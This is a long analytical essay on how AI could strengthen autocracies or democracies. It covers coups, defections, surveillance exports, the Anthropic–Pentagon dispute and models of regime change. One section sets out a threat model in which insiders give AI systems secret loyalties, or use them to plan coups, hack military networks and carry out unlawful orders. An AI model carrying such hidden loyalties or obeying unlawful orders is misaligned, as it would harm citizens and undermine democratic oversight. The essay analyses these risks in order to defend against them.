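### Oil states as an imperfect comparison

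Gulf monarchs are the nearest existing example of rulers who need little from their people. Oil pays for their governments, so they can tax lightly and have less to bargain over. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work, cannot vote and may have to leave if they lose their jobs. Citizens get good public services. Von Knebel suggests that automated autocracies might copy this arrangement and become very stable, because they would have some of the popular support that democracies rely on.

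The statistical evidence is less clear. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that rising oil income did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was already a secure democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. A windfall may entrench whoever is in power when it arrives. If AI has the same effect, Denmark is at much less risk than a country that is already backsliding.

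AI income would also differ from oil income because private companies own most of the leading AI models, whereas governments usually own the oil. A ruler might have to bargain with a handful of executives instead of millions of taxpayers, which would still limit his power, though not democratically. Gulf states also still rely on human police and soldiers, who can change sides.

### When soldiers refuse

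Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), found that large numbers of soldiers or police defected in about half of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded between 1900 and 2006. The other half succeeded without mass defection, so campaigns can win by other means. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when such defections occurred, but this is probably partly because soldiers are more willing to abandon a ruler who is already losing. Crabtree and Holbein's doubts about the data apply here too.

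The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how refusal works. The hardliners who led it wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, which thousands of people were guarding. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. The officers did not need to support democracy to refuse, as long as they thought that obeying would kill too many people or that the plotters would probably lose.

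A ruler can often get around a single refusal. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and his army took part in the killings that June. Rulers can also choose men who are unlikely to sympathise with the crowd. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had recruited many of its police from Sunni communities abroad, and in 2011 these police helped crush an uprising by mostly Shia citizens, with support from Saudi troops. In January 2026, Iran's rulers found enough men willing to shoot protesters.

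AI would therefore add least to the power of rulers like Iran's, who already have reliable forces. It would help most a leader whose soldiers and officials might well refuse orders, such as an elected president who wants to ignore a defeat. South Korea's president met such refusals when he declared martial law in 2024, and the attempt failed.

### A coup with fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone with access to a model's training might give it a secret loyalty that would remain when armies and ministries adopted it. Or the leaders of an AI project might keep its best systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack military networks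 or design weapons. Their examples of possible plotters include company heads, generals and presidents.

AI differs from a large staff of loyal people because it can be copied. Suppose a coup needs 20 military units, and each commander has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. If one AI model controls all 20 units and has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is 95%. The 36% figure is too low for a real army, because officers watch one another and often switch sides together. But their choices are still less closely linked than those of copies of one model, which start with the same training, because officers start with different friends, beliefs and fears.

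The same calculation can also favour democracy. If developers trained the model to refuse unlawful orders 99% of the time, a coup that relied on it would have only a 1% chance of getting all 20 units to obey, far less than with human commanders. The risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on how a few developers train a few models, and on whether outsiders can check their work.

So far AI has replaced little of the physical force that a coup requires. AI systems in 2026 can sort intelligence, draft orders and help choose targets, but people still load the weapons, repair the vehicles and occupy the buildings. Office work is easier to automate. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites an American official who told the *Washington Post* that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team ultimately wanted machines to replace the government's human workforce. A president who automated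 the tax office, the prosecutors and the election database would remove many people who might refuse orders, years before he could automate an infantry battalion.

AI could also protect a dictator from his own allies, since a dictator guarded by machines would have less to fear from his generals. According to Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, while popular uprisings removed only 32. Most coups replace one dictator with another, but some of the collapses that Houle and colleagues studied led to democracy, and such transitions would become rarer if there were fewer coups.

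### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only AI agents that developers have designed to obey the law, even when a superior orders them to break it. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its boss and considers the law only when breaking it might get the boss into trouble.

Human officials have personal reasons to be careful, because they can go to prison and victims can sometimes sue them. An AI agent that carries out illegal orders faces neither risk. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would have nobody to sue under American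 law, because the agent is not a legal person, the pharmacy staff acted in good faith, and some states are immune from such suits.

A government could avoid the problem by not using AI agents at all. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule this out, but they doubt it is wise, because citizens would miss out on faster services, regulators may need AI to supervise companies' AI, and rival states would use agents anyway. They prefer to bar agents from sensitive government work unless someone can demonstrate that the agents follow the law rigorously.

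A well-designed AI agent might be more likely than a person to refuse an illegal order, because a ruler cannot threaten its family or offer it a promotion. Simply stopping work would be useful, even without active resistance, because the ruler would then have to find someone else to carry out the order.

The proposal has a serious weakness, because elected leaders who dismantle democracies do so largely by passing laws. After 2010, Hungarian officials who followed the law exactly would have carried out most of Viktor Orbán's programme, and so would a law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues include core constitutional law among the rules AI agents should obey, which helps while independent judges interpret the constitution, but helps less once the ruler has appointed the judges. Law-following AI therefore protects much better against a sudden coup than against slow backsliding.

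Existing law may also permit too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, a police officer is allowed to follow one suspect down a public street, but legislators never had to consider a force that could follow everyone. The law also does not always give a clear answer in time. When a president declares an emergency, judges may need months to decide whether he had the power to do so. A sensible design would have AI agents delay irreversible actions, such as mass arrests, until a court or legislature confirmed the order.

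If the law requires governments to use law-following AI agents, someone must be able to stop the ruler from ordering more obedient ones. If his own ministry trains and tests the agents, the requirement may last only until he wants to remove it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties and several institutions to share control of the most powerful systems.

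### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An AI developer can also refuse a government directly. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. These two uses matter most here because autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and mass surveillance could find people who might organise opposition.

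Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to trace the dispute. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March he declared that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The exclusion also applied to contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department.

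The government has a reasonable case. Voters elect the president, who appoints the people in charge of the armed forces, but they have no such say over who runs Anthropic. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work during an operation. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and said it had no remote "kill switch".

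Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation and permanently blocked it. According to Techdirt, a technology blog that openly sides with Anthropic, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process beforehand. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a second designation under a 2018 law on the security of government technology.

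The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. They also found that the department had punished a refusal to accept a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law targeted deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

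On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

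The dispute shows that a developer can refuse, at least in a country with independent courts, and that refusal makes the public aware of what the government wants. But refusal is a fragile check, because the government can turn to another supplier, and other companies will be more accommodating if they fear losing every military contract. A government can also run a freely downloadable model on its own computers without any company's permission.

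It is harder to say whether developers should have this power. A company that can veto surveillance could also veto a policy that voters chose, or favour a president it likes, and its executives answer to shareholders. But "any lawful use" is a loose limit when agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a profile of almost anyone. A supplier that states narrow limits before it signs, and leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere, seems much less dangerous than one that keeps a hidden way to disable its product. Congress could settle this better than either side by legislating on both uses. Until it does, a company's refusal is one of the few checks available, though a poor substitute for a law.

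### The bad news that autocrats do not hear

Autocrats also depend on people for information, and what they get is often wrong. Officials who fear punishment report success, newspapers print the reports, and citizens keep quiet. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated the 1958 harvest so much that the state took grain villages needed to survive. Tens of millions of people starved in the famine that followed.

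Luis Martínez estimated in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) that autocracies still overstate their yearly economic growth by about 35%. At that rate, a government that reports growth of 5% really achieved about 3.7%. He compared countries' reported growth with changes in their lights at night, as recorded by satellites.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that AI could turn centralized information from a weakness of authoritarian governments into a strength. The Soviet Union collected information in one place but could not process it all, so democracies, which spread decisions among many people and firms, did better. Machine learning works best with a great deal of data, and a government that ignores privacy can gather the most. Harari later added, in *Nexus* (2024), that a dictator who relied on such a system could come under its control.

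Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace reply in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that a machine trained on false reports will repeat them. Democracies have elections, a free press and open argument to expose mistakes, while an autocrat may have nothing to check the machine against. He may also trust the machine more than he would an official, because it looks objective. His policies then produce new data that appear to confirm the old errors.

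In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts tested how censorship affects language software. They trained the same kind of model on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The Baidu Baike model associated "democracy" more closely with words such as "chaos", while the Wikipedia model associated it more closely with words such as "stability". When the researchers used the models to rate news headlines as positive or negative, the Baidu Baike model also rated headlines about democracy more negatively. A ruler who used a model trained on censored text to measure public opinion could mistake his own propaganda for what people think.

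Both sides are probably right about different kinds of information. Satellites can measure crops, lights and traffic without relying on officials, and software can compare these measurements with a governor's reports. If such tools had existed in 1958, Mao could have learned that the grain was missing, if he had wanted to know. But satellites cannot show whether people would support a rival, and frightened people will not tell the government.

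Newer AI weakens the reply somewhat. A ruler no longer has to train a model on his own censored newspapers. He can use one that was also trained on the foreign press, and limit access to a few trusted advisers. He could use it to spot implausible figures from an official or to learn that a policy failed elsewhere. But someone still has to supply honest data about his own country, and his advisers still have reason to adjust the model's instructions until its answers please him.

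Better information would help autocracies survive even if it didn't tell them what their people thought. Economic crises are among the best predictors of an autocracy's collapse, and a government that noticed a banking problem or a failed harvest early might prevent a crisis. Citizens would benefit, but autocracies would have fewer chances to become democracies.

### Democracies that govern better

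Competent government also helps democracies survive. Acemoglu and colleagues found in surveys from more than 100 countries that people who had lived longer under democracy supported it more (*(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, 2025). The effect came from living under democracies that delivered benefits such as growth, peace and public services. An elected government that used AI to shorten hospital queues or process pensions quickly might therefore strengthen support for democracy as well as for itself.

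There is little evidence so far on how AI affects public services. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation in Britain's Department for Business and Trade confirmed that staff liked the assistant but found no solid evidence that they got more done. Both trials used tools far weaker than those of late 2026, and neither measured whether the public noticed any difference.

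Automation can also damage trust. Dutch tax authorities used a risk-scoring system to help check claims for childcare benefits, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Many had to repay sums that ruined them. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021, although its leader, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later. Victims of the same mistake in an autocracy would have had much more trouble getting anyone to admit it.

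Needing fewer people could even help a government that is trying to restore democracy. With AI, a small trusted staff could trace stolen assets, review thousands of suspect appointments or keep paying benefits while the government replaced officials still loyal to the old ruler. AI would not have solved Donald Tusk's main problem in Poland, though, which was the president's vetoes of bills.

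## Cooperation among authoritarian governments

A ruler who runs short of money, police or loyal staff can sometimes borrow them from another autocracy. In August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko claimed to have won Belarus's presidential election with 80% of the vote. Huge crowds demanded that he resign, and many state television journalists walked out. Lukashenko stayed in power after Russia sent staff to replace the journalists, lent Belarus $1.5 billion and announced that it had a police force ready to help.

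### What autocrats want from one another

The political scientist Oisín Tansey thinks people use the term "autocracy promotion" too loosely. He would reserve it for governments that deliberately strengthen autocracy abroad, largely because they believe in it. The Soviet Union came close when it installed communist regimes in Eastern Europe after 1945. Far more often, a government protects one ruler who is useful to it, as Russia did in Belarus. Autocrats also learn from each other without any help. Georgia's 2024 "foreign influence" law, for instance, closely resembles one Russia passed in 2012. Companies may also sell security cameras to dictators simply to make a profit.

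Governments' motives for helping one another affect how long the help lasts. A government that supports an autocrat in order to keep a naval base, rather than out of a belief in autocracy, will support whoever lets it keep the base. Christian von Soest (2015) argues in *Democracy prevention* that autocrats help one another mainly to stay in power, to keep control of strategic regions and to develop their own economies. Cottiero (2024), in *Understanding and Interrupting Modern Day Authoritarian Collaboration*, reaches much the same conclusion from later research. However, much of this cooperation is secret, so researchers know more about treaties and summits than about deals between police forces.

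Authoritarian governments' self-interested help often fails to make other countries more autocratic. Way (2015), in *The limits of autocracy promotion*, found little evidence that Russian interference had made former Soviet countries less democratic than they would otherwise have been. Russia backed friendly incumbents, but where the government was hostile it backed the opposition, which sometimes increased political competition. Its pressure also provoked a backlash in countries with a strong anti-Russian identity. Most of the region had poor prospects for democracy even without Russian interference. *Russia's Neighborhood Policy and Its Eurasian Client States* reports that Moscow could dictate election results in the breakaway territories of Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria, but increasingly did not bother because its interests there were safe whoever won.

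Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits Way's argument about backlash, since it drove Ukraine and Moldova to apply for EU membership. Belarus fits less well, because Russian help may well have decided the outcome there, even though Russia was protecting its own position. Help given out of self-interest can still keep a dictator in office, so it is only partly reassuring that autocracy promotion is weak as a policy.

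### Patrons and their limits

Saudi Arabia's response to the Arab uprisings shows how selective patrons are. It opposed Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, did little for Tunisia's ruler, spoke up for Egypt's Hosni Mubarak and sent troops to Bahrain. Good Authority's *Why it’s good for dictators to have dictator friends* (2016), by Kevin Koehler, Alexander Schmotz and Tansey, explains these choices by how closely trade, migration, diplomacy and proximity tied each country to Saudi Arabia. Syria is a large exception, since Saudi Arabia had fairly close ties with it but came to support the rebels there. Saudi support also did not keep Mubarak in power.

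The same researchers studied such ties between autocracies over several decades. When an autocracy's trade with other autocracies was one standard deviation higher, its risk of collapse was 86% lower. The equivalent figures were 39% for diplomatic ties and 24% for migration. The trade figure is too large to be the effect of trade alone, because businesses prefer to trade with countries that already look stable.

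Great powers have a mixed record of keeping their clients in office. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) examined autocracies that had a great-power patron between 1946 and 2010. It found that Soviet patronage reduced the risk of collapse, while American, British and French patronage was not associated with longer survival. The paper proposes that this is because the Soviet Union made its clients adopt effective measures against military coups, while the Western powers left theirs vulnerable to them. This suggests that a patron helps most when it changes who controls the army.

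### Organisations that shield their members

Autocracies also protect one another through regional organisations. Debre (2025) describes three ways they do this in *Five Questions on How Dictators’ Clubs are Defending Autocracy*, an interview about her book on these organisations. The clubs give members money, troops or flattering election reports. They also discourage neighbours from helping a member's opponents, and they weaken pressure from the rest of the world. For example, when Western governments punished Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, the Venezuelan-led alliance ALBA gave him aid without conditions.

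A regional organisation can help an authoritarian leader stay in power even if some of its members are democracies. The Southern African Development Community (SADC) includes democracies such as South Africa and Botswana, but during Zimbabwe's 2008 election crisis it blocked the publication of independent election reports and helped broker a deal that kept Robert Mugabe in office. Many of the region's governing parties had fought colonial or white minority rule together, and their leaders disliked criticising one another.

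According to Debre, belonging to a regional organisation of highly autocratic states makes a regime more than six times as likely to survive. The effect looks smaller in years. In her statistical model, a regime's expected survival rises from about 40 years in one of the less autocratic organisations to about 70 in one of the most autocratic. Geography probably explains some of this difference, because neighbouring states tend to join the same regional organisations, and Gleditsch and Ward found that an autocracy surrounded by other autocracies seldom democratizes, whatever organisations it joins.

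The clubs were associated with fewer transitions to democracy but not with fewer coups that replaced one dictator with another, which makes a real effect more plausible. If their members were simply stronger states, one would expect both to be rarer. SADC protected Mugabe from voters in 2008 but did nothing when his own army removed him in 2017. A successful popular uprising might threaten rulers in neighboring countries, while a coup usually does not.

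Authoritarian governments already cooperate on surveillance and censorship. Debre reports that the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia and most of Central Asia, has helped China pursue Uyghurs abroad through shared intelligence and cross-border policing. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty obtained records of closed meetings in 2017 and 2019 at which Russian and Chinese internet regulators compared censorship methods. Little of this cooperation needed AI, but a shared blacklist is more useful to police when cameras at every border can recognise the faces on it.

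### Who buys surveillance AI

Almost any government can buy surveillance AI. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told a US congressional commission that both autocracies and democracies in Africa get Chinese surveillance tools, but use them differently. In a worldwide count in 2019, he found some form of AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Fifty-six had "safe city" systems, which typically link street cameras to a police command centre. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) also gives the figure of 56. About half of the world's advanced democracies used AI surveillance, a larger share than among autocracies. But democracies are richer, and the count does not distinguish between police looking for stolen cars and police looking for dissidents.

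*Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a report by the Washington research centre CSIS, counted 73 agreements in 52 countries up to September 2019 for the Chinese company Huawei's systems. It found that 71% were in countries that Freedom House rated partly free or not free, but over half of all countries had one of those ratings. Not-free countries had 27% of the agreements and made up about 25% of the world's countries, so Huawei hardly favoured them. Partly free countries, in many of which an opposition can still win an election, had 44% of the agreements but made up only about 30% of countries. A country's income predicted adoption about as well as its freedom did.

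*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of surveillance AI exports. It draws on 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, collected from company announcements and news reports, and analyses those among the 100 largest economies. China made 238 of these deals, with 83 countries, and the United States made 211, with 57. Because some countries trade more with China in general, the study compares these sales with China's exports of other advanced products, such as robots. On that comparison, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. Chinese aid did not explain the difference, and American sales showed no similar pattern.

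Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Purchases did not rise in the two years before the unrest, which suggests that unrest prompted them. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. However, the measure of unrest comes from news reports and includes coercion, threats and violence as well as protests. Some of those reports describe the government's own actions, such as police arresting activists, so high measured unrest may partly reflect a crackdown that had already begun.

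### Does buying it make a government more repressive?

If a government buys cameras and then jails more opponents, the cameras may have made repression easier, in which case stopping the sale would protect people. But the government may have decided on repression first and bought the cameras to carry it out. If so, it would probably respond to a blocked sale by finding another supplier or hiring more informers.

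Beraja and colleagues compared 46 autocracies and weak democracies over roughly fifteen years. Those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest had larger declines in the quality of their elections. Beraja and colleagues suggest that both the purchases and the declines came from rulers' efforts to gain more control, and they do not treat the finding as proof that the technology caused the declines. Two other results support their interpretation. Elections also got worse where such governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less precise, and mature democracies that bought from China showed no decline. The buyer's intentions and institutions therefore appear to matter more than which country sold the technology.

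They also report that only one of 21 countries with high AI imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 with low imports. These numbers are small, and if AI imports made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

African elections are a useful check, because governments there have bought a lot of this technology. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) cites research by Britain's Institute of Development Studies that found 11 African countries had spent more than $2 billion on it. Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) lists the largest totals as $470 million in Nigeria, $456 million in Mauritius and $219 million in Kenya. An earlier report by the Institute of Development Studies found that Ghana, Morocco and Zambia had each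 spent over $250 million. According to the South China Morning Post, the researchers say governments have often used the systems against political opponents and activists.

Yet voters removed several of these governments: Zambia's in 2021, and Senegal's, Ghana's and Mauritius's in 2024. In Mauritius, leaked recordings suggested that the authorities had been tapping phones, and the opposition then won 60 of the 62 elected seats on the main islands. Street cameras do not change how people vote, and a government can lose votes if it is caught spying.

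Imported surveillance systems may matter more where voters cannot remove the ruler. In November 2020, Ugandans protested after police arrested the opposition candidate Bobi Wine. Soldiers and police killed dozens of people, and the police then used Huawei cameras to track down suspects. This is consistent with surveillance mainly weakening protest, but it does not show how many of the suspects the police would have caught without the cameras.

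A better test would compare cities in one country that received the same system at different times, as Xu did in China. If delays in delivery had nothing to do with local politics, it would be much easier to attribute any difference in arrests to the cameras. Researchers could do this in Kenya or Pakistan with contracts and court records, though the governments have little reason to release them.

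### Suppliers in democracies

Autocracies do not depend on China for this technology. In Beraja and colleagues' data, autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5 surveillance AI deals each, of which 2.2 were with China and 0.8 with the United States. About two thirds were with other countries. Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems after China, and South Korean and Israeli companies also sell surveillance technology in Africa. The number of deals doesn't show their value or how the technology is used, and a German sale might be a security system for a bridge. But the data suggest that a determined ruler could still choose from many other suppliers if Chinese ones were boycotted.

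Amnesty International reported in 2025 that Pakistan's national internet firewall first used equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. When Sandvine withdrew, Pakistan continued its censorship with a system from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company linked to one of the designers of China's own firewall. That system used some American and French components. Leaked documents show that Geedge also supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar.

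Three of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced some kind of ban on selling facial recognition. These bans do not explain why China sells disproportionately to autocracies, because it was already doing so before the first ban in 2018.

### Downloadable models and export rules

A ministry can download an open-weight AI model without telling anyone, whereas a "safe city" needs a contract, a loan and engineers. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, while the best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

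People mostly choose these models because they are good and cheap. The Republican chairs of two US House committees complained in November 2026 that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting them too. China also gets help from abroad. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. In the terms used above, this is trade or learning, and calling it autocracy promotion would be an exaggeration.

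China has little leverage over a government that has already downloaded Kimi. The developer keeps some influence because the model has a political slant and users will want later versions, but a government with competent programmers can retrain the model to praise its own leader instead of China's.

China may now be trying to keep more control over its AI technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website or app. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. If the rules take effect, a foreign government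 that wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own computers will need Beijing's permission. Beijing could then favour friendly rulers, though the draft doesn't require this.

The United States is competing for the same customers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and models to finished applications, with the stated purpose of extending American leadership and making other countries less dependent on rivals' technology. The order does not require buyers to hold fair elections. A ruler with two competing suppliers can refuse political conditions from either, much as dictators did when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for clients during the Cold War.

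### Is AI cheaper and more durable than troops or loans?

AI could make the support authoritarian governments give one another more durable, because software costs almost nothing to copy and remains in place after a patron loses interest. Military support is easier to lose, as Syria shows. Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed militias kept Bashar al-Assad in power for years, but by late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Iran's allies, and rebels took Damascus in under two weeks.

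| Kind of help | Cost to the helper | What the ruler has to supply | Common way for it to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | Money and lives | Bases or political loyalty | The patron needs them elsewhere |
| Loans | Money it may not get back | Repayment or resources | The money runs out |
| Camera systems | Little, if the buyer pays | Electricity, technicians and police | Equipment breaks or nobody uses the data |
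| Downloaded model | Almost nothing | Computers, local data and skilled staff | Officials feed it bad data |

So far, most AI surveillance has not been cheap or simple to maintain. *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa Privacy Rights and Regulatory Gaps*, by the law firm CMS, explains that Chinese banks fund much of Africa's spending through soft loans that must be spent on Chinese equipment. Nigeria's $470 million matches the price of a contract it gave the Chinese company ZTE in 2010 for cameras and police communications. Nigerian legislators later demanded to know why the cameras did not work. In Kenya, Huawei claimed that crime had fallen by 46% in the areas its system covered, but CSIS found that police figures showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. Huawei replied, in BloombergQuint's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*, that such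 comparisons can mislead because its equipment helps the police analyse crime better.

Working equipment can also go to waste. Feldstein told Olvera that security agencies often do not share data with one another, so a system may do much less than its seller promised. A dictator may even want his agencies to distrust each other, because rivals are less likely to plot against him together. Facial recognition can also be inaccurate. When the US standards agency NIST tested it in 2019, many of the algorithms mistook one person for another far more often among East and West Africans than among Eastern Europeans. Local photographs can help correct this, but the buyer then has to hand over its citizens' data or train the system itself.

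Buyers also have to trust the seller. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years, which China denied. Once a country has built its police system around one company, replacing that company is expensive. The technology's durability can therefore work against the ruler, who has to stay on good terms with whoever repairs and updates it.

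Advanced AI would remove some of these obstacles. An open model that can program and maintain computer systems could do much of the work that governments now hire the seller's engineers to do, and it could connect databases that were not designed to work together. That would make a ruler less dependent on any foreign supplier. But the model would not make the interior ministry and the army share their files, and the ruler would still need chips.

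The most useful thing an autocrat could get from another may be help in controlling his own staff. Soviet patronage worked because it protected client rulers from their own officers, which regional organisations do not do. Software that reads officers' messages and maps who meets whom could provide that protection without foreign advisers. AI could also do some of what Russia did in Belarus. When state television journalists walked out in 2020, Lukashenko needed people from Moscow to keep his channels on the air. With the AI presenters and scriptwriting of 2026, a ruler might need only the few technicians who had stayed at work.

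## How the effects would add up across countries and decades

In any one country, AI may do no more than help a ruler survive a protest that would otherwise have toppled him, or let an elected president capture the courts a few years sooner. A war or a debt crisis could easily matter more. But AI could have such effects every year in many countries, and small effects repeated that often can greatly change how many democracies there are in fifty years.

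### A model with two rates

Suppose each year every autocracy has a chance p of becoming a democracy, and every democracy has a chance q of breaking down. If D is the share of countries that are democracies, transitions add p(1 − D) to that share each year and breakdowns subtract qD. The share stops changing when these two amounts are equal, at D = p/(p + q).

As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table starts with a p of 1.5%, which is close to Gleditsch and Ward's overall figure, and an invented q of 1%.

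| Case | p | q | Long-run share of democracies | Years to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5% | 1% | 60% | 27 |
| Half as many transitions | 0.75% | 1% | 43% | 39 |
| Half as many transitions, more breakdowns | 0.75% | 1.5% | 33% | 30 |
| Both kinds of regime last twice as long | 0.75% | 0.5% | 60% | 55 |

The long-run share of democracies depends only on the ratio of p to q, while the speed of change depends on their sum. If AI made democracies and autocracies harder to dislodge by the same proportion, as in the last row, the long-run share would not change, but the average autocracy would last 133 years instead of 67.

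The damage would also be hard to see at first. A world that began with 60% democracies and moved to the rates in the third row would still have about 55% ten years later. V-Dem's margin of error for the number of democracies in 2025 is more than twice as wide as that drop. Counting transitions to democracy would give an earlier warning. With 92 autocracies, a p of 1.5% produces about 14 transitions in a decade, and a p of 0.75% produces about seven. Even if p stayed at 1.5%, about one decade in 28 would have seven or fewer transitions by chance if transitions were independent. Because transitions cluster, it would happen more often.

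### What two centuries of data suggest

Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, estimated such rates from the Polity scores of 195 countries from 1800 to 2018. The scores have 21 steps, from full autocracy to full democracy. He counted how often countries moved from each step to every other step within a year, and gave moves that had never happened a small chance. He then calculated how countries would eventually be spread across the steps if those rates continued forever.

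The answer was about 46% full democracies, 28% autocracies and the rest partial democracies. The median full democracy would take 244 years to become an autocracy, and the median full autocracy 69 years to become a democracy. Countries in the middle of the scale were the least stable, with a 22% chance of changing score in any year, compared with 2.5% for the most autocratic ones. Epstein, Bates and colleagues also found that partial democracies were the most volatile kind of regime. A model with only two kinds of regime can't represent this volatility, so Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Long-Run Equilibrium for the Proportion of Competitive Regimes*, derived a version of the formula that includes semi-democracies.

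In Klimm's model, the share of autocracies rises to 34% in 2063 and then begins to fall. It rises at first because the world had many partial democracies in 2018, which are unstable and, over the next few decades, more likely to become autocracies than full democracies. The model predicts these decades of democratic decline without including AI, so a decline by itself would not be evidence that AI had caused it.

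The longer forecasts deserve less trust. The 244-year lifetime is longer than the period the data cover. Klimm also acknowledges that 1800 to 2018 was an unusually good time for democracy, so his model probably overestimates how often countries become more democratic. The model also assumes that past rates will continue, an assumption that people worried about AI reject.

### When neighbours change the odds

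Both models leave out the effect countries have on each other, but democratic neighbours make an autocracy more likely to democratize. The simplest way to include this is to make p proportional to the share of democracies, D, and q proportional to the share of autocracies, so that p = aD and q = b(1 − D). The share of democracies then changes by (a − b)D(1 − D) a year. Democracy eventually spreads to every country if a is larger than b, and disappears from all of them if b is larger.

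Suppose a is 3% and b is 2%. When half of all countries are democracies, p is 1.5% and q is 1%, just as before, but the long-run share is now 100% instead of 60%. If AI reduced a to 1.9%, the long-run share would be zero, but the fall from 50% to 10% would take more than 2,000 years because a and b would be almost equal. In this version, we can learn very little about the next century from the long-run share.

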